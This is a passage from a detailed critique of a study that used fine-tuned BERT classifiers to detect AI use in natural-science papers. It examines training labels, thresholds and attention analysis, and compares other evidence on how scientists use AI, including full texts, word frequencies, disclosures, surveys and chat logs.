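To check whether their findings depend on OpenAlex's broad coverage, Hao and colleagues repeated their analysis on papers that also appear in Web of Science. They matched 23,576,370 papers, or 57% of their collection, by DOI or PubMed identifier. This second analysis covered 3,620,795 researchers, compared with 5,377,346 in the main one. They report that all the results were consistent with the originals.

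OpenAlex includes many small journals that Web of Science leaves out, and some OpenAlex records may not be research. If the findings came mainly from the other 17.7 million papers, they should have weakened or disappeared in the repeat.

The repeat cannot make up for missing abstracts, because it starts from the 41.3 million papers that had already passed the filters. It also keeps any AI conference papers that Web of Science covers. The team's description of the repeat does not give the share of the 23.6 million papers that were flagged. That share would have shown whether AI papers are more common in the more selective database.

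Most importantly, the repeat uses the same classifier on a different set of papers. A geology paper wrongly flagged in the main analysis is still wrongly flagged in the repeat, as long as Web of Science includes it. The two sets of results could therefore agree closely even if many labels were wrong.

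## Training a language model to recognise AI papers

Fine-tuning BERT took about 580,000 labelled examples over two rounds. Labelling them by hand, at one minute each, would have taken nearly 10,000 hours. Hao and colleagues avoided this by using a paper's venue, the journal or conference in which it appeared, as a stand-in for its content. They used papers from AI venues as positive examples and randomly chosen papers from other venues as negative ones.

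These labels take almost no work to produce, but they reflect where authors published rather than what methods they used. A biologist who trains a neural network and publishes in a biology journal has written an AI paper, but it becomes a negative example if it is drawn at random.

### Two rounds of examples

The first round used four journals and four large conferences. The journals were *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Machine Learning*, *Artificial Intelligence* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The conferences were the International Conference on Machine Learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The team took every paper from these venues that belonged to at least one of the six natural sciences, and a random 1% of the other papers in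 those sciences. Taking both groups from the same six sciences was sensible, because otherwise the model could have done well just by distinguishing computer science from biology.

The list omits NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the main conferences on computer vision and language processing. A NeurIPS paper with a physics tag could therefore have served as a negative example in the first round.

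The second round was meant to produce a more precise set of positive examples. The team ran the first model over the whole of OpenAlex and averaged the AI probabilities of all the papers in each venue. A venue qualified if its average was above 80% and it had more than 100 papers. Venues with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in their names also qualified. (Six of the original eight qualify by name. *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the International Conference on Learning Representations would have needed to pass the 80% test.)

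| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 26,165 | 31,311 |
| Negative examples | 291,035 | 231,258 |
| Positives as a share of all examples | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Negatives per positive | 11.1 | 7.4 |

If a conference has 200 papers, of which 170 score 0.97 and 30 score 0.10, its average is 0.84 and it qualifies. All of its natural-science papers then become positive examples, including any of the 30 that the first model rated as unlikely to be AI. A radiology journal in which half the papers use neural networks would average around 0.5 and contribute no positive examples. Its AI papers are the kind the study was designed to find, but they could only enter the training data as negative examples.

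The search is also somewhat circular, because a model trained on eight venues will tend to find venues that resemble them. Although the search covered all of OpenAlex, it added a net total of only 5,146 positive examples, an increase of 20%. The gain was probably small mainly because papers had to belong to a natural science.

### Why there are fewer than 413,000 negatives

One per cent of the 41.3 million papers is about 413,000, well above the number of negative examples in either round. If the team did sample 1%, it drew from about 29.1 million papers in the first round and 23.1 million in the second.

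The likely explanation is that the training papers came from a different database. Hao and colleagues state in their 2024 preprint that they extracted the training and validation sets from the Microsoft Academic Graph, the dataset that OpenAlex replaced. The preprint also gives the same numbers of positives and negatives as the Nature study, although 1% of its main collection of 67,930,490 papers would be about 679,000. So the team seems to have kept its training data when it changed the main collection.

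This does not explain why the second round has almost 60,000 fewer negatives than the first. Moving about 5,000 papers from the pool of negatives to the positives would shrink a 1% sample of the pool by only about 50. The team may have filtered papers more strictly the second time, but it does not mention this in its description of the method.

If the training papers did come from Microsoft's dataset, they almost certainly predate ChatGPT, because OpenAlex had already replaced that dataset by early 2022. BERT itself dates from 2018. The classifier would then have had to recognise papers about chatbots from terms already common in AI research, such as "language model". It seems able to do this, since its labels match the human experts' about as well on papers from 2023 onward as on older ones.

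### From title and abstract to a score

The team used a version of BERT called bert-base-uncased, which ignores capitalisation. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, the components that let the model relate one word to another. The team trained one copy on titles and another on abstracts.

The study's own title, "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus", can serve as an example of how this works:

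1. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of about 30,000. This title becomes 13 tokens, counting each apostrophe and the stray "s" after the second one.
2. The tokenizer adds a marker at each end, which makes 15 tokens. The limit for titles is 16, so the whole title fits.
3. BERT represents each token as 768 numbers. Each of the 12 layers adjusts these numbers using the other tokens in the text, so that "contract" next to "expand" ends up with different numbers from "contract" next to "lawyer".
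4. A final layer converts the result into two numbers, $z_{AI}$ and $z_{non}$, and the softmax function turns these into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{AI}}}{e^{z_{AI}} + e^{z_{non}}}$$

If the two numbers were 2 and −1, for example, the probability would be 0.95.

The abstract goes through the same steps in the other copy of BERT, with a limit of 256 tokens. By a rough hand count, the study's published abstract has a little under 300, so the tokenizer discards the end, including the closing sentence, where the authors suggest that AI tools automate established fields instead of exploring new ones. This hardly matters here, because the abstract mentions AI in its first line.

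The title limit can remove more useful information. The study cites a 2023 paper by Gilson and colleagues whose title opens with the question "How does ChatGPT perform on the United States medical licensing examination?" and then turns to what large language models mean for medical teaching and testing. The word "ChatGPT" is not on BERT's list, so the tokenizer breaks it into "chat", "gp" and "t". The markers take up two places, so the limit cuts the title off at about the question mark. The title model never receives the words "large language models", and the only remaining sign of AI is three fragments of a name that did not exist when Google built BERT.

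Long medical abstracts are also cut short. BERT's token list comes from general prose, so it splits many technical terms into several tokens, and 254 tokens may cover fewer than 200 words of a clinical abstract. (According to the code repository of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, SciBERT's vocabulary was built from scientific papers, so it would split fewer technical terms.) A 300-word abstract could lose its last third, which usually contains results and conclusions. Most descriptions of methods come earlier and would be kept. BERT can handle 512 tokens, so the lower limit was a choice, presumably to save computing time.

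### Combining the models

The team averages the outputs of the title and abstract models. With a cut-off of 0.5, a paper that scores 0.10 on its title and 0.95 on its abstract would count as AI, because its average is 0.525. A paper with the same abstract score but a title score of 0.02 would not, because its average is 0.485. A paper that shows AI use only in its abstract can therefore be missed if its title score is too close to zero.

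It is not entirely clear whether the team averages the two models' outputs before or after applying softmax. With two models and a cut-off of 0.5, the order changes the scores but not the labels. For example, a title at 0.30 and an abstract at 0.98 average to 0.64 after softmax, but averaging the raw outputs first gives 0.82. Anyone using a higher cut-off would need to know which order the team used.

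According to a caption in the supplement, the final results combine the best models from both stages. This could mean that four copies of BERT contribute to each label, or only that the team used the best first-stage model to choose venues and the best second-stage model to label papers. The supplement gives no formula for combining the stages.

### How the team trained the models and chose the best ones

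In each round, the team set aside a random 10% of the examples for validation and trained on the rest. Training ran for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, and the second round started from the best model of the first. BERT's developers recommended two to four epochs for fine-tuning. Training for 30 makes it easier for a model to memorise its examples, but the team kept the version with the highest F1-score on the validation set, which should have limited any harm from this.

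That F1-score measures how well the model predicts venues. If the model flags a radiology journal paper that trained a neural network, this counts as a mistake in validation. Choosing the model with the highest score could therefore favour one that is worse at finding AI in ordinary science journals.

The validation set for the second round may also have been too easy. If the team made a new random split and all the first-round positives were still in the data, the model had already trained on about three-quarters of the positives in the new validation set during the first round. Someone building a similar classifier could avoid this by holding out the same papers in every round. The comparison with human experts does not have this problem because it uses separate labels.

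### Positive examples that are mostly about methods

The eight original venues mainly publish new AI methods, which Ding and colleagues call Foundational work, but the study was meant to find natural scientists who use AI in their research. A typical abstract from a machine-learning conference proposes an algorithm and reports that it beats earlier ones on standard datasets, while an abstract by biologists who used a neural network to count cells may be almost entirely about the cells.

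This mismatch can cause errors in both directions. The classifier may miss the cell biologists' paper, because the abstract has only one phrase about a neural network in 200 words of biology. It may also flag a physics paper that proposes an optimisation algorithm without using AI, because the abstract is written like a conference paper's.

The positive examples are not a representative sample of scientists using AI, although the natural-science filter and the rule about venue names both help. A conference paper tagged as biology is more likely to mention proteins or patients, and the venue rule would admit a journal on artificial intelligence in medicine. The second round did not change the mix much. If all the original positives stayed in, they made up 84% of the total.

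### AI papers among the negative examples

A random sample of scientific papers will contain some that used AI. If the true share is 0.75%, the first round's negative examples included about 2,200 AI papers and the second round's about 1,700. Training pushed the model to give these papers low scores, even though it was supposed to find papers like them.

This situation is usually called learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning. Some items are known positives, and the rest are an unsorted mixture of positives and negatives. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey the field in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*. Researchers have used PU learning to look for fake reviews and for genes that cause disease. Biologists know some of the genes that cause a disease, but they cannot assume that all the others are harmless.

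Much of the theory assumes that the known positives are "selected completely at random", so that they are a fair sample of all positives. Elkan and Noto showed in 2008 that, under this assumption, a model trained with the unlabelled items as negatives can still rank everything in the right order. Its scores will be too low, but they can be corrected.

The assumption does not hold here, because papers in AI venues are not a fair sample of natural-science papers that use AI. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about checking the assumption. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) deals with known positives that differ from the ones being sought, which is close to the situation in this study. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) is about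 the difficulty of measuring how well such methods work. Hao and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that treats every randomly drawn paper as a true negative.

This probably does less harm than one might expect, but the amount depends on the type of paper.

The outcome depends on how the team handled the class imbalance. Negatives outnumbered positives by 11 to 1 in the first round, so the team drew positives repeatedly, with replacement, until the two classes were the same size, which made each positive count about 11 times.

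Suppose that papers using neural networks on brain scans make up 0.5% of the first-round positives and 0.1% of the negatives. That gives 131 positive examples and 291 negative ones. If each example were counted once, a model that treats all such papers alike would learn to give them a score of 131/422, or 0.31. Counting each positive 11.1 times raises the 131 to about 1,455 and the score to 0.83. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would then flag these papers, even though 291 of them were wrongly labelled as negative.

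Suppose drug trials that mention AI in one sentence make up 0.001% of the positives and 0.01% of the negatives. Among these trials, negatives would outnumber positives by ten to one even after repetition, so the trials would score about 0.09 and the classifier would miss them.

More generally, if $f_{venue}(x)$ is how common a type of text is among the AI-venue papers and $f_{random}(x)$ is how common it is among the randomly drawn ones, then an ideal model trained on balanced data gives a score $s$ for which

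$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{f_{venue}(x)}{f_{random}(x)}$$

A score above 0.5 means that text like the paper's is more common in AI venues than in the rest of natural science. This is a lower threshold than "probably an AI paper", which may help explain why some of the flagged papers rely on principal component analysis or other statistics.

The team could fairly easily have cleaned the second round's negatives by using its first model to remove likely AI papers. It used that model to choose venues, but it describes no such cleaning of individual papers. Wu, Min and colleagues faced a similar problem with patents in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*. They used patent classification codes to refine their training labels, with a method inspired by PU learning, and their models substantially outperformed existing ones, including those of the US patent office.

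### What a score of 0.5 means

Repeating the positives also changes how to interpret the scores. The model trained on data in which half the examples were positive, whereas AI papers may make up less than 1% of the full collection. If $\pi$ is the true share of AI papers, and the model's scores are accurate for balanced data, the chance that a paper with score $s$ is an AI paper is

$$P = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

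With $\pi$ = 0.75%, this gives:

| Score | Chance that the paper is an AI paper |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.9925 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 88% |

A paper that scores 0.5 is no more likely to be an AI paper than one picked at random. A paper needs a score of 0.9925 to have an even chance of being one. The formula assumes that none of the negatives are AI papers. If 0.75% of them are, and the positives are a fair sample, the score needed for an even chance falls slightly, to about 0.985.

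The choice of cut-off could therefore matter a great deal, but the team gives none in the Methods section or the supplement. The usual default for a model with two outputs is to choose the larger, which is the same as a cut-off of 0.5. Anyone planning to reuse the labels can look for the actual rule in the team's code on GitHub.

A cut-off of 0.5 might still produce few errors, because the table gives the chance for papers with exactly that score, and most flagged papers may score much higher. Fine-tuned language models tend to produce scores very close to 0 or 1, especially after long training. If hardly any papers score between 0.5 and 0.99, moving the cut-off within that range would change few labels. But such a model is also overconfident, so its scores no longer fit the formula, and a score of 0.999 might not mean an 88% chance. The study does not include a chart of how the 41.3 million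 scores are distributed, which would show how sensitive the total is to the cut-off.

The preprint suggests that the total can change a lot. In it, Hao and colleagues flagged 1,068,694 papers, or 1.57% of the collection, about twice the published share of 0.75%. The training counts were the same, and the F1-score against experts was almost identical (0.876, compared with 0.875). The change in the collection may account for the whole difference. A different cut-off could also have contributed, and this can't be ruled out because neither version states the value used.

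Anyone building a similar classifier can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the cut-off on a random sample of hand-labelled papers from the full collection. They would need a large sample because AI papers are so rare, or they could add extra papers with high scores and then correct for over-representing them.

### What the attention pictures show

To show how the classifier reaches its decisions, the team published pictures of its attention weights for five papers. In each BERT layer, every token takes in information from the others, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each. For one attention head, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

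$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the head computes from the two tokens, and $d$ is the length of each list, 64 in this version of BERT. The weights for each token add up to 1. The team averaged the weights to get one value for each word.

Four of the pictures show correctly flagged papers, including the brain-imaging paper by Damoiseaux and colleagues. In the other three, "neural network" and "large language model" stand out. This is reassuring, since high weights on "patients" or "the" would have suggested a problem. But these are mostly easy cases. A keyword search would have found the 2018 chemistry paper, which has "deep neural networks and symbolic AI" in its title.

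The fifth picture shows a paper that the classifier wrongly flagged as using AI. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, appeared in *Comptes Rendus Géoscience* in 2005, though the picture's caption gives the year as 2006. The paper is about how to describe "deep uncertainty", in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, in reports on climate change. Human experts confirmed that it does not use AI.

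Hao and colleagues point to high attention weights on "representing" and "deep". Both words are common in AI research, as in "representation learning" and "deep neural network", but they have their ordinary meanings here. The title is 12 tokens long, including its markers, so truncation did not cause the error.

Their explanation is plausible, but the whole phrase "representing … uncertainty" may instead have misled the classifier, because it would fit well in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. AI researchers have written about how to represent uncertainty since the days of expert systems, which often had to reason from incomplete evidence. If so, other papers about uncertainty in climate science or medicine could be misclassified even if they never use the word "deep".

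Attention weights cannot show which explanation is right, and researchers disagree about how much they explain. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same output. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights fit the same decision, neither can be taken as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had searched for the alternative weights separately for each text, which does not show that a trained model would learn them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

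Both papers studied older and simpler networks than BERT, in which the link between a weight and a word is more direct. In BERT's later layers, the numbers for "deep" already contain information from "uncertainty" and the rest of the title, so a high weight on "deep" may partly reflect those other words. A high weight also doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score.

A more direct test is to change the text and run the classifier again. If replacing "deep uncertainty" with "severe uncertainty" lowered the climate paper's score from 0.99 to 0.10, that would show that the word "deep" had raised the score. The team reports no test of this kind. It concludes that such mistakes appear to be rare, based on the F1-score from its comparison with human experts rather than on the pictures.

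## AI use that titles and abstracts do not reveal

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their method "misses subtle and unmentioned forms of AI use". These hidden uses are of several kinds, and each would need a different method to find it:

- Authors name an AI method in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. A search of the full text can find these papers.
- AI is built into a database, a program or an instrument. The authors may not mention it, or even know about it.
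- Authors ask a chatbot to write code, summarise articles or suggest ideas. This often leaves no trace in the paper.
- Authors use a chatbot to write or edit the text. Few of them say so, but the choice of words can be a clue.

(The classifier may also miss a paper whose abstract does mention AI, if it does so in a single phrase and the rest is ordinary biology or medicine.)

### AI named only in the full text

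Castro Torres and colleagues classified papers twice, once by putting the abstract into a prompt and once by putting in the text of the methods section. They found the methods section by searching section titles for words such as "methods", "materials" and "procedure", which worked for 95.5% of papers.

The researchers identified 26,390 AI-based papers (7.6% of the total) from the full texts, between three and four times as many as the 7,202 (2.1%) they identified from the abstracts.

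If the same ratio applied to the Nature study, its count of flagged papers would rise from 310,957 to about 1.14 million, or 2.8% of the collection. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different papers and define AI differently. The Nature classifier also flags some papers that only discuss AI, most of which a search of methods sections would leave out. The 7.6% figure may itself be too high, because a longer text gives a model more chances to make a mistake, such as counting a paper whose methods section mentions a neural network that somebody else used.

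Castro Torres and colleagues also found that AI use grew proportionally faster when they measured it from abstracts. In the Nature study, Hao and colleagues report that the share of flagged papers rose by a factor of 10.70 in geology and 51.89 in biology between 1980 and 2025. Some of that rise could come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI in the abstract. If true use in a field grew fourfold, from 1% to 4% of papers, while the proportion of those papers that mention AI in the abstract went from 20% to 40%, the share of all papers that use AI and mention it in the abstract would grow eightfold, from 0.2% to 1.6%.

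*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) makes a similar comparison for research that relies on supercomputers. A search for AI terms in titles, abstracts and author keywords identified 9% of the papers in its full-text sample. The search was precise, but it missed papers that described AI in the jargon of their own field or mentioned it only within a longer discussion of methods. A language model that read the full texts found these papers. A fine-tuned model like the one in the Nature study should handle jargon better than a keyword list, but it cannot detect a method that the abstract leaves out.

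### AI inside databases, software and instruments

Full texts help less when the AI is part of something that scientists use routinely, such as AlphaFold's predicted protein structures. A biologist can download a predicted structure from a database in the same way as one that another laboratory measured, and the resulting paper may be entirely about the protein.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied how research changed after AlphaFold's protein structure predictions became available. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Scientists still determine structures by experiment at nearly the same rate, and they seem to use the predictions to help with that work. AlphaFold therefore appears to have influenced which proteins scientists study, including in mainly experimental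 projects.

AI use is even harder to detect when it is built into instruments. Some microscopes and medical scanners come with software that uses a neural network to remove noise from images. Authors might name the manufacturer and model of a scanner without knowing how its software works. There is no obvious way to identify these papers from their text, and it is debatable whether they should be counted, because a definition that included every such scanner would make a large part of medicine "AI-augmented".

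### Estimating AI-assisted writing from word frequencies

Researchers can estimate how much scientific text chatbots have helped to write because chatbots use certain words unusually often. One method compares how often a word appears across many papers after the release of ChatGPT with how often it would have appeared if earlier trends had continued.

For example, 4% of abstracts might have been expected to contain the word "crucial" in some year, when in fact 9% did. Call the expected share $q$ and the observed share $p$. If chatbots put the word in a share $r$ of the abstracts they edit, and everyone else keeps writing as before, then the share of abstracts edited by chatbots is

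$$f = \frac{p-q}{r-q}$$

If $r$ is 30%, $f$ is 5/26, or 19%. Usually nobody knows $r$, but it cannot exceed 100%, so $f$ is at least $p-q$, here 5%. This is why such studies tend to report a minimum. Hao and colleagues cite *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) also relies on marker words and estimates that more than 10% of papers contain them.

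The estimate's weak point is its assumption that people who don't use AI keep writing as before. People pick up words from what they read, so "crucial" could spread to authors who have never used a chatbot, which would make the estimate too high. Topics also change, and a new disease can make dozens of words more common. The estimate can also be too low when authors delete words known as signs of ChatGPT, or when newer models use different ones.

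A minimum for a whole field does not show which papers had help. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed to know this for *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science*, because they wanted to follow individual authors. They collected preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three sites:

- 1.2 million from arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. They excluded papers in the main AI categories, which left 859,000.
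- 221,000 from bioRxiv, which covers biology.
- 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. (This is the figure in the article. The supplement describes a restricted sample of 394,000.)

For each site, the team took 2,000 abstracts a month from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They now had human and AI versions of the same abstracts and could calculate how often each word appears in a sentence of either kind. From these frequencies they computed two probabilities for any new sentence $x$: $P(x)$ if a person wrote it, and $Q(x)$ if the model did. For an abstract with $m$ sentences, they then looked for the proportion of AI-modified sentences, $\alpha$, that best fits the text:

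$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

The team counted an abstract as AI-assisted if $\hat{\alpha}$ was above 0.1 and the preprint appeared after December 2022. The 0.1 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as there is no accepted standard. The team chose it because scores above roughly 0.1 became more common after the release of ChatGPT, and scores below it became less common.

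A single sentence can push an abstract past this threshold. If one sentence in a five-sentence abstract is 20 times as likely to come from the model as from a person, and the other four are half as likely, $\hat{\alpha}$ is 0.36. An author who is unusually fond of words the model favors could therefore be misclassified. The same formula gives much steadier results when applied to thousands of abstracts together, because individual quirks matter less.

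The main result is that authors posted more preprints after their first AI-assisted abstract than similar authors with no such abstract: 36.2% more on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv for those at Asian institutions. This fits the idea that chatbots help most by reducing the effort of writing in a second language.

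Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses only abstracts, cannot identify which co-author used the chatbot, and almost certainly misses authors who edited its output heavily. They also treat an author as a user in every month after the first detection, much as the Nature study counts a scientist as an AI user on the basis of one flagged paper. The method can detect authors only when they post a preprint, so those who post more often have more chances to be detected, and the date of "adoption" depends partly on productivity. Comparing adopters with similar authors over time reduces this problem but may not remove it.

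The Nature study would detect hardly any of this writing help. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited newer and less-cited work after they started using language models, whereas flagged papers in the Nature study cover a narrower range of topics. These results can both be right, because one concerns references and the other concerns topics, but it would be a mistake to apply either to "AI users" in general.

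### How often authors disclose AI help

Many journals now require authors to disclose AI use, but disclosure statements mostly reflect where authors have to fill in a form, so they are not a simple measure of how many use AI.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had adopted an AI policy, usually one that requires disclosure. Use of AI writing tools grew just as fast in those journals as in journals without a policy. The study also searched the full texts of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, explicitly disclosed AI use.

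*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports much higher figures for engineering, at 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. The rule used to find these articles accepts only statements that AI was used on the text, and someone read every document it selected. Part of the difference from He and Bu comes from the choice of papers. He and Bu got their full texts through download links in OpenAlex, which mostly lead to open-access versions. The engineering sample also includes subscription articles, such as those from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI.

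In computer science, according to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 64% of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) contain an AI disclosure statement, as do 40% of papers at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Many of the statements reveal little. Identical text appears in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026, which suggests that authors copied it without thinking much about what they had done.

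Authors also disclose their AI use selectively. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* cites a small sample of disclosures in which about 80% of authors reported using AI for proofreading and editing, and about 3.5% for generating text. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, 28% of researchers said they had used AI for editing and 8% for producing a draft. Editing was 23 times as common as text generation in the disclosures but only 3.5 times as common as drafting in the survey. The categories don't match exactly, but authors seem more willing to admit to uncontroversial uses.

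Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, describes a huge gap between how widely scientists use AI in writing and how often they acknowledge it, according to a Chinese news report, 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026). Disclosure rates range from 0.1% to 64% depending on the field, publisher and year, so nobody could use disclosure statements to correct the Nature study's labels.

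### What scientists report and what usage logs contain

Three studies from autumn 2026 measure AI use directly, by asking scientists about it or by analysing what they type. AI companies produced or helped produce all three.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, and nearly half said they use some form of AI every day. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46.6% of those surveyed use AI intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. Codreanu, Imas and their colleagues work mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, with some at universities.

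Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT. All three work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to another Chinese report, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). OpenAI's web page summarising the findings, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, adds that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

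Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions, 128,914 on Claude and 78,135 on its programming tool, Claude Code (Business Science Daily, *AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Data analysis was the most common task, at 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 2026). Writing was second on Claude, at 32.0% (*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary, 2026).

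| Study | What it counts | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues (survey) | 637 people | Scientists outside the US and UK, and those who do not join online survey panels |
| Liao and colleagues | 1,819 people and their messages | Anyone not enrolled in OpenAI's plan for academic researchers; medicine is not among the seven fields compared |
| Anthropic | 207,049 sessions, 2 August to 30 September 2026 | Accounts on business or university plans, and anyone who does not use Claude |

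Only the survey can be used to estimate how many scientists use AI, because the logs include only people who use it. The survey probably overstates the number, since, as Hall points out, people on online panels may use AI more than most. The OpenAI comparison is also limited because it leaves out medicine, which accounts for 59% of the papers in the Nature study.

In the OpenAI study, 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop ideas, but generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2% of Claude sessions. Most of this difference comes from how the two companies counted. OpenAI's figure includes anyone who sent at least three messages about ideas during the study, even if they also sent 300 about code. Anthropic's figure is a share of all sessions, and Anthropic notes that people may also work out ideas in sessions labelled as something else.

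Outsiders cannot easily check any of these numbers. OpenAI used software to sort the messages into categories, and its researchers saw only the categories. This protected the scientists' privacy, but no person verified the labels. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, notes in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* that earlier usage reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and others gave aggregate results without the underlying data. Ai2 released the queries and interaction logs from its own tools. AI companies also have a commercial interest in showing that scientists find their products useful. This gives more reason to doubt the claims about time saved than the finding that many scientists use chatbots for reading and writing, which agrees with the evidence from word frequencies.

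Much of this activity could never be detected from a paper. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts. This leaves no trace in their own publications. Liao told reporters that it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

### Why the share of flagged papers is so much lower

The Nature study flagged 0.75% of papers over 45 years as using AI, and the share is higher in recent years. Its chart for December 2020 to March 2025 has an axis labelled from 0 to 2%, so the share since 2023 is probably in that range. It cannot be above 6.5%, which would be the share if all 310,957 flagged papers were among the 4,797,614 published in the generative era. Even that upper limit is far below the share of scientists who use AI daily, which is nearly half.

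A hypothetical laboratory shows how both can be true. It has 20 scientists, who publish 30 papers in a year. Ten of them use a chatbot every day, mainly to read articles and write code. The scientists used a chatbot to help edit the text of 12 papers. One paper, with five authors from the laboratory, involved training a neural network, and its abstract mentions this.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
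| Papers with AI in the abstract | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Scientists with such a paper | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Papers with AI-edited text | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Scientists who use AI daily | 10 of 20 (50%) |

A paper usually has several authors, so counting people gives a higher figure than counting papers, even when the same papers are labelled as using AI. The axis on the Nature study's chart of researchers who have adopted AI goes up to 15%, compared with 2% on its chart of papers.

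Timing also explains some of the gap. The Nature collection ends in March 2025, and a paper published that month may describe work from 2023. The survey and logs are from 2026, after much more capable models had become available.

The AI use that titles and abstracts do not reveal includes specialised models as well as chatbots. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised models, such as those that predict a protein's structure or tomorrow's weather, about as much as they use coding assistants. These models are research methods, which the Nature study set out to find. Some of the papers that rely on them name AI in the abstract, and the classifier may flag those. The results of Castro Torres and colleagues suggest that a larger number mention it only in the methods section, and the Nature study would count most of these as research done without AI.

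## Other ways to detect AI use in papers

The most common way to find papers that use AI is to search for keywords. Newer methods use a classifier trained on subject tags or a language model that reads each paper. Some studies compare all papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT, without labeling which ones used AI.

### Keyword and phrase lists

Gao and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, drew their list of AI phrases from AI papers. They started with 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019 in the Microsoft Academic Graph and treated those in five of its fields as AI papers. They extracted two- and three-word phrases, such as "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network", from the titles and abstracts of these papers, then looked for the same phrases in every discipline and year.

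Their 2023 preprint, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), describes the resulting score as a dot product. If phrase $i$ appears $a_i$ times per AI paper and $b_i$ times per biology paper in a given year, biology's score for that year is

$$S = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

Suppose the only two phrases are "deep learning", which appears 0.10 times per AI paper and 0.01 times per biology paper, and "random forest", which appears 0.02 times per paper in both fields. The score is (0.10 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.02) = 0.0014, or 0.14%, although as many as 3% of the biology papers may contain one of the phrases. Gao and Wang report that the score for computer science rose from 0.5% in 2000 to 1.3% in 2019. These figures are weighted frequencies, not shares of papers, so they aren't comparable with the 0.75% in the Nature study.

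Gao and Wang also measured how quickly such a list becomes outdated. They kept the phrases and their frequencies fixed at 2015 and recalculated the scores for later years. By 2019, the up-to-date list gave a score 37% higher than the 2015 list in computer science and 22% higher on average across disciplines.

They acknowledge that a phrase can mean different things in different contexts. Their 30 most frequent AI phrases for 2019 include "image quality" and "facial expression", which a radiologist or a psychologist could easily use in work that involves no AI.

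Two invented abstracts show both problems. The list contains "neural network", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "pattern recognition".

- "Immune cells detect bacteria through pattern recognition receptors. We removed one of these receptors from mice and infected them with *Salmonella*. They died sooner than normal mice."
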